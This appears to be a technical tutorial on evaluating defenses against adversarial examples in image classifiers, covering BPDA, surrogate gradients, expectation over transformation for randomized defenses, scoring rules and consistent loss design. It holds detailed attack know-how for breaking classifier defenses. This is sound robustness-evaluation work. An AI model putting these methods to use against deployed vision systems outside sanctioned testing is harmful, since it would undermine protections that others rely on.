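Some defenses run an optimization loop on every input. Defense-GAN, also from 2018, uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a random vector $z$ into an image resembling the training data. To classify $x$, it searches for the $z$ whose image $G(z)$ is closest to $x$, then classifies $G(z)$ instead. The search takes many gradient steps from several random starting points. The designers hoped that the generator could not reproduce an adversarial perturbation.

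They tested this on MNIST by treating each step of the loop as a layer and differentiating through every step. Even with no limit on the perturbation, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on their strongest model, so the gradients were evidently not working.

Athalye's group removed the loop from the calculation by reparameterization, the change of variables $x = h(z)$ introduced earlier. Because the loop leaves $h(z)$ unchanged, the classifier's output is simply $f(h(z))$. For Defense-GAN, $h$ is the generator itself, because the closest generated image to a generated image should be that same image. The attack minimizes

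$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the new image close to the original, and $\ell$ is low when the classifier gets the image wrong. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it doesn't vanish. All of these attacks succeeded against the classifier, with an average distortion of 0.0027 on a normalized $L_2$ scale, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. Running 50,000 steps took less than a minute per image.

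These images would defeat a version of Defense-GAN that always found the closest generated image, but the real search is imprecise and often moves them far enough to undo the attack. The fallback, BPDA, lowered accuracy to 55% at a distortion of about 0.005. The remaining accuracy seems to come from errors in the search, so it is poor evidence for the idea behind the defense. If the search were more accurate, the first attack should work.

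BPDA has since exposed a similar problem in newer classifiers that run an optimization loop on each input. These classifiers appear robust to PGD, but in *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025), their accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST dropped significantly when BPDA treated the loop as the identity on the backward pass. The paper still describes them as "inherently adversarially robust to gradient-based white box attacks", which is hard to accept because BPDA is such an attack.

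### When BPDA fails

BPDA gives poor gradients when the stand-in is far from the real component, as when the identity function replaces a diffusion purifier. Evaluators still use BPDA on these purifiers, mainly to save time and memory. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) includes such an attack and acknowledges that the attack ignores the effect of purification on the gradients. High accuracy under this attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

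Training a network as the stand-in doesn't always work. In *Keep It Real*, a trained network worked well against the compression model Hyperprior, but the same approach failed on a diffusion purifier after about 2,000 GPU-hours. The researchers suspect that the network couldn't capture the purifier's variability, since it returns visibly different images for the same input. They then attacked a weaker version with only nine diffusion steps, few enough to differentiate through exactly. After 100 PGD iterations, they estimated worst-case accuracy at 14.1% on 64 images that were originally classified correctly. This attack took about 96 GPU-hours. The weaker version was an easier target, so the comparison doesn't show how much the exact gradient helped, but exact gradients through a shortened defense were clearly the better use of computing time.

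BPDA also helps little when no smooth function closely approximates the component. Tramèr and colleagues left finding a smooth approximation of k-Winners-Take-All as an open exercise, and broke the defense with a search that estimates the gradient from many nearby points.

A detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) raises a related difficulty. LID compares the distances from an input to its nearest neighbors among a batch of normal images. The calculation is differentiable, but its gradient accounts only for the current neighbors, which change as the input moves. When the detector's designers added LID to their attack's loss, the attack never succeeded, even with unlimited perturbations. Athalye and colleagues broke the defense without a gradient through the detector, by making adversarial examples that the classifier labeled with high confidence. At a perturbation budget of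 0.015, the classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of these images, compared with 98% of unmodified ones.

Using BPDA where it isn't needed can make an attack worse, as it did with SABRE's differentiable filter. BPDA also doesn't fix a badly designed loss, such as the four-term loss that one detector's designers used.

### Testing the stand-in

Before running a long attack, the attacker should check that the stand-in's gradient predicts how the real defense behaves. A quick first test is to compare the outputs of the component and the stand-in on clean and slightly perturbed images. If they differ by much more than the perturbation budget, the stand-in is suspect. A small difference isn't enough to approve it, because two functions can have similar outputs but very different slopes, as rounding and the identity do.

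The two-point gradient check described earlier also works here if the points are further apart than the component's jumps are. In the rounding example, moving the pixel from 0.42 to 0.62 raises the loss by 0.8, a slope of 4, which matches the stand-in's gradient.

To test the stand-in on whole images, the attacker can move a few dozen test images by the full budget in the direction of the stand-in's gradient. The real defense's loss should rise clearly more than for random changes of the same size, and reversing the direction should give a lower loss. If all three directions give similar results, the gradient is little use, and more PGD steps probably won't help. With a randomized defense, the attacker should average each measurement over many draws so that noise doesn't hide the difference.

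If the component has a shorter or simpler version that is differentiable, its exact gradient provides another comparison.

### Spiking and quantized networks

Recent work on spiking neural networks shows how much the choice of stand-in can matter. A neuron in such a network adds up its inputs over several time steps and outputs 1 when the total reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. This step function has no usable gradient, so even training requires a stand-in, called a surrogate gradient. An attack has to use a surrogate gradient at every neuron and time step, so errors in the surrogate can accumulate.

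One common surrogate is

$$s(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2\big[1 + (\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha u)^2\big]}$$

where $u$ is the neuron's distance above the threshold and $\alpha$ sets how sharp the curve is. At $u = 1$, the surrogate is 0.092 for $\alpha = 2$ but only 0.020 for $\alpha = 10$. A sharp curve follows the real step more closely, but it leaves almost no gradient for neurons far from the threshold. A flat curve keeps the gradient alive but describes the real network less accurately.

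The best surrogate for an attack may differ from the one that worked best in training. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) attacked one CIFAR-10 network with a single gradient step at a budget of 8/255, changing only the surrogate. The success rate ranged from 21.0% to 84.7%, and the network's own training surrogate gave 73.0%. The best result came from a bell-shaped curve whose width depends on how much the neurons' totals vary. With PGD, the choice hardly mattered on an ordinary network, where the training surrogate already succeeded 99.8% of the time. On an adversarially trained network, the bell-shaped surrogate raised success from 28.2% to 62.2%.

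Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, went further and adjusted the curve's sharpness separately for each neuron and time step while the attack ran. The curve is sharp for neurons that stay close to the threshold and flatter for those further away. The table shows the results on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, using the same search algorithm each time.

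| Surrogate used in the attack | Attack success |
| --- | --- |
| Bell-shaped curve from the earlier paper | 68.8% |
| The network's training surrogate | 75.1% |
| Fixed curve, with sharpness tuned for the attack | 84.0% |
| Sharpness adjusted during the attack | 88.4% |

Tuning one fixed value gave about two thirds of the improvement over the training surrogate, so it is worth trying before anything more elaborate. The gain was larger for another type of neuron, where the attack's success rate rose from 78.6% to 98.6%.

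The bell-shaped curve did worse here than the training surrogate, which contradicts the earlier paper. Wang and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons favored surrogates that raise the loss quickly at first, because they stopped after ten PGD steps. Their own method succeeded slightly less often than an older one (62.8% versus 63.6%) when the network received its input as random binary signals.

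No surrogate works best in every case, so an evaluator can try several on each input and count the attack as successful if any of them works. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) does this and warns that attacking with only the surrogate used in training can make a defense look more robust than it is.

Quantized networks, which restrict internal values to a few levels, raise the same problem. *QCLR* (2026) presents a quantization-based defense for systems that recognize human actions from the movement of a skeleton. The paper tests it using BPDA with a straight-through estimator, another name for the identity stand-in. It also uses BASAR, an attack that needs no gradients and is a useful second test because it doesn't depend on the stand-in. BASAR always succeeds by design, so the paper measures how much the attack has to distort the movement. These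 results aren't directly comparable with the success rates of the gradient attacks.

A poor surrogate can weaken the defense as well as the evaluation. Adversarial training for spiking networks typically generates examples with five to ten PGD steps, using the same surrogate used to train the network. Wang's group argues that these examples are far from the worst the network could face.

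## Attacking defenses that use randomness

Some defenses make random choices every time they classify an input, such as which pixels to delete or how much noise to add. PGD can compute a gradient through such a defense, but that gradient applies only to one set of choices. The defense chooses again at the next step, and again when the attacker submits the finished image, so a perturbation that works against one set of choices may fail against another.

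Suppose the gradient with respect to one pixel varies between draws like a normal variable with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. Raising the pixel helps the attack on average, but the noise is ten times larger than the signal. The average of $n$ draws has standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, so its sign is right with probability $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{n})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 54% for one draw, about 74% for 40 and about 98% for 400. PGD under an $L_\infty$ budget uses only the sign, so with one draw per step it moves this pixel the wrong way 46% of the time.

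### Averaging the gradient

The attacker wants a perturbation that works on draws nobody can predict, so the natural quantity to raise is the average loss over the defense's randomness $r$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x+\delta), y)\big]$$

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate from $n$ independent draws:

$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(f_r(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y)$$

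In expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker averages the gradient over new draws of the defense's randomness at every step and passes the average to PGD or any other gradient attack. If part of the defense isn't differentiable, the attacker uses BPDA on each draw before averaging.

Where the attack takes the average should depend on how the defense classifies. The formula above suits a defense that classifies from a single draw. *Stochastic Security* (2020) proposes a defense that averages the logits over many draws before it picks a class, so the paper's attack also averages the logits first and then computes the loss once. The two methods can give very different losses. Suppose there are two classes, and the true class leads by 6 on one draw and trails by 2 on another. The averaged logits favor the true class by 2, so the defense answers correctly, and the cross-entropy loss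 is only 0.13. Averaging the losses from the two draws instead gives 1.06, which makes the attack look more successful than it is.

### Random resizing and activation pruning

Two of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues attacked in 2018 relied mainly on randomness. One scales an image 299 pixels wide to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then pads it with zeros in a random position to 331 pixels, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Its designers tested it with an attack on a small, fixed set of these combinations, and the model still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack. They dismissed an attack over many more combinations as "computationally impossible".

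Drawing a fresh sample at each step is enough, so an attacker doesn't have to cover every combination. Athalye and colleagues found that the designers' attack had overfitted to its fixed set. EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0% at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031, and the model predicted the attacker's chosen class every time.

The other defense, stochastic activation pruning (SAP), randomly sets some of each layer's values to zero, with large values more likely to be kept than small ones. Its designers tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye's group averaged ten gradients per step and reported 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

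*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) explains that this result was wrong. SAP averages its output over several runs, but Carlini had left this step out when he rebuilt the defense. To recover the published clean accuracy of about 83%, he had to draw twice as many values per layer as the designers prescribed, which weakened the pruning. With the error corrected, the 2018 attack no longer worked, producing the chosen class less than half the time even after more than 10,000 steps.

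Adversarial examples made on the network without pruning did better, succeeding 70% of the time. This suggested using BPDA in a way Athalye's group hadn't tried, running SAP on the forward pass but computing the gradient as if no values had been dropped. This attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. SAP is therefore still broken, but not by EOT alone. The need for a different setting should have exposed the mistake in 2018. Dhillon and Carlini say nobody would have found it without the code released with both papers.

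### ME-Net

ME-Net (2019) deletes a large share of an image's pixels at random and fills in the gaps by matrix estimation, which treats the image as a table of numbers with a simple underlying pattern. The classifier trains on several such reconstructions of every image but is given only one at test time.

ME-Net closely resembled defenses that attackers had already broken, but its designers' evaluation was fairly thorough, and Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know why the earlier attacks seemed to fail. The designers' main attack was PGD with BPDA, which treated the whole preprocessing step as the identity when computing gradients. They restarted the attack from several random points but used only one random mask per gradient, and restarts don't help much if every run follows noisy gradients. Their score-based and decision-based attacks also failed, but such attacks generally do badly against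 random defenses. Two further attacks they designed for ME-Net did worse than plain PGD with BPDA.

Tramèr's group first reproduced the main attack with 200 steps on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, then changed only the number of masks per gradient.

| Attack | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD with BPDA, one mask per step | 35% | 50% |
| PGD with BPDA, average over 40 masks | 15% | 32% |

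The standard model still had 15% accuracy, possibly because ME-Net's output fluctuates. When ME-Net classified the same input several times, an unlucky mask sometimes caused an error. This fluctuation may also make it harder to find a perturbation that works reliably.

They then checked whether the preprocessing roughly returns the original image, as the stand-in assumes. On CIFAR-10 it didn't, because the reconstruction method hardly filled in the gaps and its output was almost the same as the masked image. They also tried a more exact attack. Since masking is differentiable, they computed the gradient through the mask and used BPDA only for the reconstruction, but this made the attack slightly worse.

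They don't explain this. The exact gradient may have been noisier because it is zero for every deleted pixel, so each pixel gets information from only some of the 40 masks, while the cruder version gives every pixel a value for every mask.

While looking for bugs in their own attack, they removed the preprocessing and attacked the classifier alone. They couldn't get its accuracy below 10%, although it had never trained on adversarial examples. Training on masked images had apparently made the network somewhat robust, as the designers had hoped, so 15% was a plausible limit for the attack on the full defense. A second version of ME-Net uses a slower reconstruction method that takes about a second per image. Its accuracy fell to 13% under the same attack without further tuning.

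### Mixup Inference

Mixup Inference blends an input $x$ with other images $s_k$ and averages the logits $z$:

$$\hat z(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z\big(0.6\,x + 0.4\,s_k\big)$$

In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, $K$ is 15 and the $s_k$ are random images that the model labels differently from $x$. Blending shrinks any perturbation to 60% of its size, and the designers also hoped that moving so far from $x$ would stop the perturbation from working.

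The defense's paper reported almost the same accuracy against an attacker who knew about the defense as against one who didn't. An adaptive attack should reduce accuracy much more than one that ignores the defense, so Tramèr's group suspected that the paper's adaptive attack was flawed. The attack ran PGD several times on the same image and averaged the resulting perturbations, even though each run had failed.

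Averaging perturbations also leaves part of the perturbation budget unused. If one run raises a pixel by 8/255 and another lowers it by 8/255, the average leaves it unchanged. When an attacker averages gradients instead, PGD still takes a full step in the direction given by the average gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues computed the gradient through the complete mixing step, with 15 new images at each of 50 PGD steps. This attack reduced accuracy from roughly 57% to 43.9%, almost the base model's level. They used no averaging beyond the defense's own, and thought more steps or repetitions would probably lower accuracy further.

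### How many draws to use

Averaging 40 draws takes 40 times as much computation per step, which the attacker could instead use to take 40 times as many steps with one draw each. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov et al., 2022) repeated several earlier breaks with one draw per step, using smaller steps or more of them where necessary.

| Defense | With averaging (steps × draws) | Success | One draw per step | Success |
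| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input transformations (2018) | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| SAP | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| The Odds are Odd | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The SAP result may include the faulty reconstruction, because Gao and colleagues used the earlier attackers' official code. The other results show that EOT was often unnecessary. PGD already averages over draws across its steps, since errors in different steps partly cancel. In the one-pixel example, 400 small steps with one draw each move the pixel in the right direction overall about 94% of the time, compared with 98% for one step that averages 400 draws. This assumes the average gradient stays the same throughout and the pixel doesn't reach the edge of the budget.

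Gao and colleagues still recommend EOT for defenses with a lot of randomness. In *DRIFT* (2025), attacking the paper's own random defense with 20 draws per step instead of 5 lowered robust accuracy by 5.8 points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at 8/255. At the larger budget, over 6 of those points came from increasing the draws from 10 to 20, so 20 may not have been enough. Against purifiers, extra draws can stop helping sooner. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, using five draws instead of one made transferred attacks considerably stronger, but using ten added little and took much longer.

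An attacker can check how noisy the gradients are by computing two averaged gradients from separate draws and measuring their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones. If every pixel behaved like the one above, the similarity would be about 0.01 with one draw, 0.29 with 40 and 0.80 with 400. A value near zero means each step is mostly noise, so the attacker needs more draws or many small steps. More draws won't fix a wrong objective, which was the problem with the designers' own EOT attack on The Odds are Odd.

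### Scoring the attack

A random defense may classify the same adversarial image correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, so the score depends on how many tries must be wrong for the attack to count as a success. Athalye and colleagues sometimes used a strict rule that counts an attack as successful only if the defense is wrong on all ten of ten tries. Random resizing still had 0.0% accuracy under this rule. The most lenient rule requires only one error in ten tries. The table shows the result under each rule for images that fool the defense on different fractions of tries.

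| Share of draws that fail | Average over draws | Wrong ten times out of ten | Wrong at least once in ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | about 0% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% | about 100% |

The average is the best default because it estimates what happens on a single submission. The strict rule suits an attacker who needs a reliable image, and the lenient one suits an attacker who can resubmit freely. Whichever rule an evaluator picks, they should apply it to unmodified images too. If a defense misclassifies each clean image on 5% of draws, about 40% of clean images will be misclassified at least once in ten tries, and those errors should not be counted as attack successes. *Keep It Real* mentions this problem with diffusion purifiers, which sometimes cause errors on images that the system otherwise classifies correctly.

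The attack's success also has to be measured on new random draws. Suppose the attack's perturbations have no effect, the defense makes random errors 5% of the time, and the attack stops at the first error. Within 100 steps, the attack will appear to succeed 99.4% of the time, but the image it returns will be misclassified on only 5% of later draws. To avoid this, an attacker can test several candidate images on one set of draws, keep the best, and measure its success on another set.

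### Whether randomness adds security

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that white-box defenses should avoid randomness where possible, though some designers have claimed that unpredictability is itself a protection. The researchers made deterministic versions of three random defenses by resetting the random seed before every input, then attacked both versions of each with PGD.

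Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. It was about equally robust with and without fresh noise once it used at least five copies (the usual number is 100). Lucas and colleagues concluded that the benefit came from combining several answers rather than from unpredictable noise. A defense that uses an energy model to move noisy images toward the training data also did about equally well either way.

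DiffPure is a harder case for Lucas and colleagues. Its robust accuracy was 88% in the original version, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. Three patterns were enough to match the original. Lucas and colleagues stress that most of the robustness survived, but fixing the noise removed most of the robustness that Liu and Wei measured under PGD.

Attack strength probably explains much of the difference. Lucas's group reused the PGD implementation from DiffPure's original evaluation, and later researchers criticized that evaluation's gradients. A weak attack fails against both versions, which makes them look alike. This also makes the similar results for the other two defenses less convincing, though Lucas's group did show that PGD was no more successful against a fixed seed.

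An attacker can exploit randomness without using gradients by submitting the same image repeatedly. If a random defense classifies an image correctly 99% of the time, the chance that it does so on all of 100 tries is only 37% ($0.99^{100}$). A deterministic defense gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting gains nothing. But an attacker who can resubmit can usually also change the image slightly between tries, and a deterministic defense may classify the changed images differently.

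Gao and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt these defenses. Designers usually train the model to give stable answers despite the randomness, because otherwise accuracy on clean inputs suffers. But the more stable the answers are, the less the randomness affects the attack. In their example, two classes of numbers are normally distributed with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1, and a classifier looks only at the sign. The defense adds random noise with mean 1. For noise with standard deviation 1 and an attacker's budget of 0.5, their formulas give the following results.

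| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy over all inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise added, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Same, with a vote over very many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The third column shows robustness as Gao and colleagues define it. By that definition, noise helps less once the classifier adapts to it and stops helping once the defense uses voting. The last column shows the more usual measure, by which noise never helps in this example. This one-dimensional example is weak evidence about image networks, but Gao and colleagues also found in experiments on real images that robustness fell when they trained models to tolerate the defense's transformations.

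Both groups accept that randomness hinders black-box attacks. In slides about the work, Gao gives this as a reason that random defenses are still useful. Lucas and colleagues count it as a disadvantage for evaluators, who lose a standard test for gradient masking. Making the defense deterministic restores that test and allows others. For example, Lucas and colleagues searched a grid of points in a few random directions around each image and compared the results with PGD in the same directions. On k-Winners-Take-All, the grid search found 95% of the images known to be vulnerable, while a single PGD run found 63%. On an undefended network, PGD found 92%.

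Fixing the seed removes randomized smoothing's mathematical guarantee, which depends on fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues therefore ask designers who keep the randomness to also supply a deterministic version for testing.

### Diffusion purifiers and the cost of sampling

Liu and Wei argue that EOT cannot remove the gradient masking that randomness causes in diffusion purifiers. They regard EOT as a transfer attack because it optimizes against an average of many purifiers and is then tested against a single one. The correlation between the EOT direction and the best direction for one fixed draw was only 0.17, and the correlation between the best directions for two different fixed draws was 0.08.

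The EOT gradient may be right despite these low correlations. If each draw's direction is a common signal plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.08 between draws means that even a perfect average would have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.08}$, or about 0.28, with any one of them. In this simple model, more draws would help somewhat, but the rest of the gap comes from differences between draws that no attacker can predict. Tests with fixed noise and tests with EOT are more useful together, as a range. Knowing the draw can only help the attacker, so the best possible attack with known noise leaves accuracy no higher than the best possible attack without it. In Liu and Wei's experiments, that places the random purifier's robust accuracy roughly between the 23.7% they measured with fixed noise and the 59.3% with EOT. Stronger attacks could lower both figures.

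Narrowing the range takes a lot of compute, because every draw requires a full run of the purifier. Evaluations from 2026 differ greatly in how many draws their compute budgets allow.

| Evaluation | PGD steps × draws | Purifier runs per input | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NADD, CIFAR-10 | 200 × 20 | 4,000 | Exact where affordable |
| NADD, ImageNet | 20 × 20 | 400 | Exact where affordable |
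| TARO, CIFAR-10 | 20 × 20 | 400 | One-step approximation |
| Audio deepfake detection | 20 × 8 | 160 | Identity (BPDA) |

Papers sometimes use weaker tests to limit computation or to make results comparable. *NADD* (2026) falls back on DiffPure's approximate method when exact gradients are too demanding to compute. *TARO* (2026) uses 20 draws for both the attack and the defense, fewer for the defense than in the evaluation it builds on. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) limited its test to 240 recordings and left out one competing purifier because each evaluation needed three diffusion passes. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites evidence that PGD with EOT works better than AutoAttack on these defenses, but evaluates with AutoAttack, using full gradients, to allow comparison with adversarial training.

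*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) shows how to compute exact gradients with memory use that doesn't grow with the number of purification steps. Memory is then no longer a reason to approximate the gradients, but the attacker still has to run the purifier for every draw. When computing time is short, testing fewer images is better than using fewer draws, because the evaluator can report the resulting standard error, which is at most five percentage points with 100 images. Using too few draws makes the defense look more robust by an unknown amount.

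## Writing a loss that encodes the defense's decision rule

Once usable gradients reach the input, the attacker has to choose a loss to maximize. Most evaluations start with cross-entropy, which suits an ordinary classifier but may not suit a defense that compares distances instead of logits or also checks inputs with a detector. The safer method is to write down the exact condition under which the attack succeeds and derive the loss from it.

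An attack on an ordinary classifier succeeds when some wrong class has a larger logit than the true class $y$. Moving both sides of that inequality to the left gives the margin loss, which is positive exactly when the attack succeeds:

$$L_{\text{margin}}(x', y) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i(x') - z_y(x')$$

If a detector with score $h$ is also part of the defense, the input must also satisfy $h(x') \ge \tau$, which gives the attacker a second quantity to raise, $h(x') - \tau$. The attacker can raise the two quantities in turn, as in the last example below, or combine them in a weighted sum, which has its own problems.

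### Two properties to test

A loss should be consistent, meaning that a higher value always indicates a stronger attack. It should also be easy to optimize, so that its gradient leads the search upward from a typical clean image. A loss can have either property without the other.

A loss that equals 1 when the defense is wrong and 0 otherwise is perfectly consistent, but its gradient is zero wherever it is defined, so PGD can't use it.

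Suppose a defense picks the class with the highest score, and the attacker maximizes a loss equal to the highest score among the wrong classes. The true class has a score of 6 and the best wrong class has 2. A perturbation that adds 3 to both raises the loss from 2 to 5, but the prediction is the same because the true class still leads 9 to 5. The gradients work well and the loss curve looks like progress. The margin loss would have stayed at −4, correctly showing no progress.

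Tramèr and colleagues found inconsistent losses in many evaluations and consider them a deeper problem than losses that are hard to optimize. A better search can't fix an inconsistent loss, because the defense may correctly classify even the image with the highest possible loss.

Cross-entropy is itself slightly inconsistent. If three classes have probabilities 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, and the first class is correct, the loss is 1.08 and the prediction is right. If the probabilities are instead 0.45, 0.55 and 0, the loss falls to 0.80 but the prediction is wrong. When both outcomes are within the perturbation budget, an attack that maximizes cross-entropy produces the first outcome, which the model still classifies correctly.

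The attacker can test a loss on paper by looking for ways to raise it without fooling the defense, such as adding the same amount to every score or raising a score that the defense never uses. The attacker can also compute the loss for some images that fool the full defense and some that don't. If the images that don't fool it often have the higher loss, the loss needs changing. An inconsistent loss may still be worth a quick try, since one was enough to break EMPIR, but a failed attack with such a loss is little evidence that the defense is robust.

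### Cross-entropy and the margin loss

In terms of logits, cross-entropy is $-z_y + \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$. The second term is a smooth version of the maximum logit, so cross-entropy and the margin loss often lead to similar attacks. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, found that the two did about equally well on most models and that the margin loss did slightly better on some.

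Cross-entropy and the margin loss differ most when the model is very confident. The slope of cross-entropy then shrinks toward zero, as with the ballot classifiers, while the margin loss keeps a constant slope. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the slope of cross-entropy with respect to the true class's logit is −0.33. With 20, 10 and 0 it is −0.000045, and with 200, 100 and 0 a 32-bit program computes it as exactly zero.

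Defensive distillation produces such logits. It trains a network with the logits divided by a temperature $T$, but leaves out the division when classifying new inputs. At $T = 100$, the network learns logits about 100 times larger than usual. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that high temperatures could shrink the gradients attackers use by factors of up to $10^{30}$, and presented this as lower sensitivity to perturbations. Attack success on MNIST fell from 91% at $T = 1$ to 0.5% at $T = 100$.

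Carlini and Wagner attacked the logits of distilled networks directly and succeeded every time (*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2016). The distillation temperature had almost no effect on how large the perturbation had to be (the correlation was −0.05), so distillation had only made the older attacks fail.

A quick fix is to divide the logits by a large constant before the softmax. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner did this along with two other minor changes to a standard attack. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. But the same division did not make a one-step gradient attack succeed on distilled networks, and they could not explain why.

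Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on MNIST to choose the loss for the C&W attack described earlier. In this attack, a constant $c$ weights the objective against the perturbation's size. These are the results for four of the objectives, with a change of variables keeping the pixels in range.

| What the attack lowers | Success, average target | Mean $L_2$ size of successes | Success, hardest target |
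| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy for the target class | 100% | 4.35 | 100% |
| Gap between the highest other probability and the target's | 44% | 3.22 | 18% |
| Shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 | 24% |
| Gap between the highest other logit and the target's | 100% | 3.47 | 100% |

The loss that uses the gap between probabilities has the smallest mean perturbation only because the attack failed on the harder images. Among the losses that always succeeded, cross-entropy needed the largest perturbations. The paper calls cross-entropy the worst of the seven, which is hard to reconcile with the much lower success rates of the losses based directly on probabilities.

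Carlini and Wagner explain that no single value of $c$ suits a loss based on probabilities, and they later gave the same explanation for the dropout detector. A $c$ large enough to start the attack later prevents it from keeping the perturbation small. They measured an average slope of about $2^{-20}$ at the clean image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, which is more than 500,000 times as steep.

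They extend this explanation to cross-entropy, but the logarithm largely cancels the effect. The slope of $-\log p_t$ with respect to the target's logit is $-(1 - p_t)$, which is close to −1 while $p_t$ is small. That would explain why cross-entropy always succeeded. It also means a targeted attack with cross-entropy can get a usable gradient from a very confident model, provided the program computes the softmax and logarithm together in a numerically stable way.

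PGD doesn't balance the loss against the perturbation's size, so it has no constant $c$ to get wrong.

The margin loss is a good default but not always the best choice. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the margin loss was the most reliable single loss on average but did worse than cross-entropy on some models. Using both within one PGD run lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average. A gain of that size helps refine an estimate, but it wouldn't fix an attack whose loss describes the wrong goal.

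### One attack for each wrong class

The margin loss contains a maximum, so each step pushes the input toward whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit. The attacker may be unable to reach that class within the budget.

Suppose an input has a single value, which the attacker may change by $\delta$ between −1 and 1. Class 1 trails the true class by $1.5 - 1.2\delta$, and class 2 trails it by $1.5 + 2\delta$. If PGD starts above zero, class 1 is closer, so PGD raises $\delta$ to 1, where class 1 still trails by 0.3. If it starts below zero, class 2 is closer, so PGD lowers $\delta$ to −1, where class 2 leads by 0.5. A random start therefore works half the time, and trying two raises that to 75%.

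A multi-targeted attack runs PGD once for each wrong class $t$, using the loss $z_t - z_y$, and keeps any successful perturbation. In the example, the run for class 2 succeeds from every starting point. Gowal and colleagues, who use a similar example, prove that this attack always finds the best perturbation if the network is linear within the budget. Each loss is then linear too, so PGD can reach its maximum from any starting point. On a million random three-class linear classifiers, ordinary PGD with two starts found 96.16% of the possible attacks, and 92.39% when the attacker could reach only one of the two wrong classes.

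Real networks aren't linear, but adversarially trained ones are often almost linear close to an image. With the same number of gradient steps, multi-targeting lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for well-tuned PGD. On their MNIST model, which is far less linear, ordinary PGD did slightly better, lowering accuracy to 88.21% compared with 88.43% for multi-targeting. Gowal's group suggests that for less linear models, it is better to use the computation for more random starts with a single loss.

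The multi-targeted attack needs more computation as the number of classes grows. At 100 steps per run, it takes 900 steps instead of 100 for one CIFAR-10 image, and would take 99,900 for one ImageNet image. The attacker can reduce this by targeting only the wrong classes with the highest logits. On three ImageNet models, two targets were enough to beat ordinary PGD with the same computation. The choice of loss also changed how two of those models compared. Ordinary PGD made a network with added denoising layers look more robust than the version without them, but the two were about equally robust under the multi-targeted attack.

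These gains are small against an ordinary classifier. Fixing the target class can help much more when a defense has an unusual decision rule, because a consistent loss is often easier to write for one class than for all of them.

### Max-Mahalanobis centers

*Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed MMC, the defense that picks the class whose fixed center $\mu_i$ is nearest to the image's features $g(x)$. The centers are all 10 units from the origin and as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the squared distance between any two is about 222. If the logits are negative squared distances, an image whose features equal its class's center has one logit at 0 and nine near −222, so cross-entropy has no usable gradient. Tramèr's group observed similar logit values.

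Dividing the logits by a large constant restores a gradient but, as described earlier, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. One possible reason is that when all nine wrong centers are equally far away, the rescaled cross-entropy loss pulls the features toward all of them at once. The combined pull is from the true center straight toward the origin, and the features have to travel 10 units in that direction before the prediction can change. Moving toward a single wrong center takes only 7.5 units, because the boundary is halfway between the two centers.

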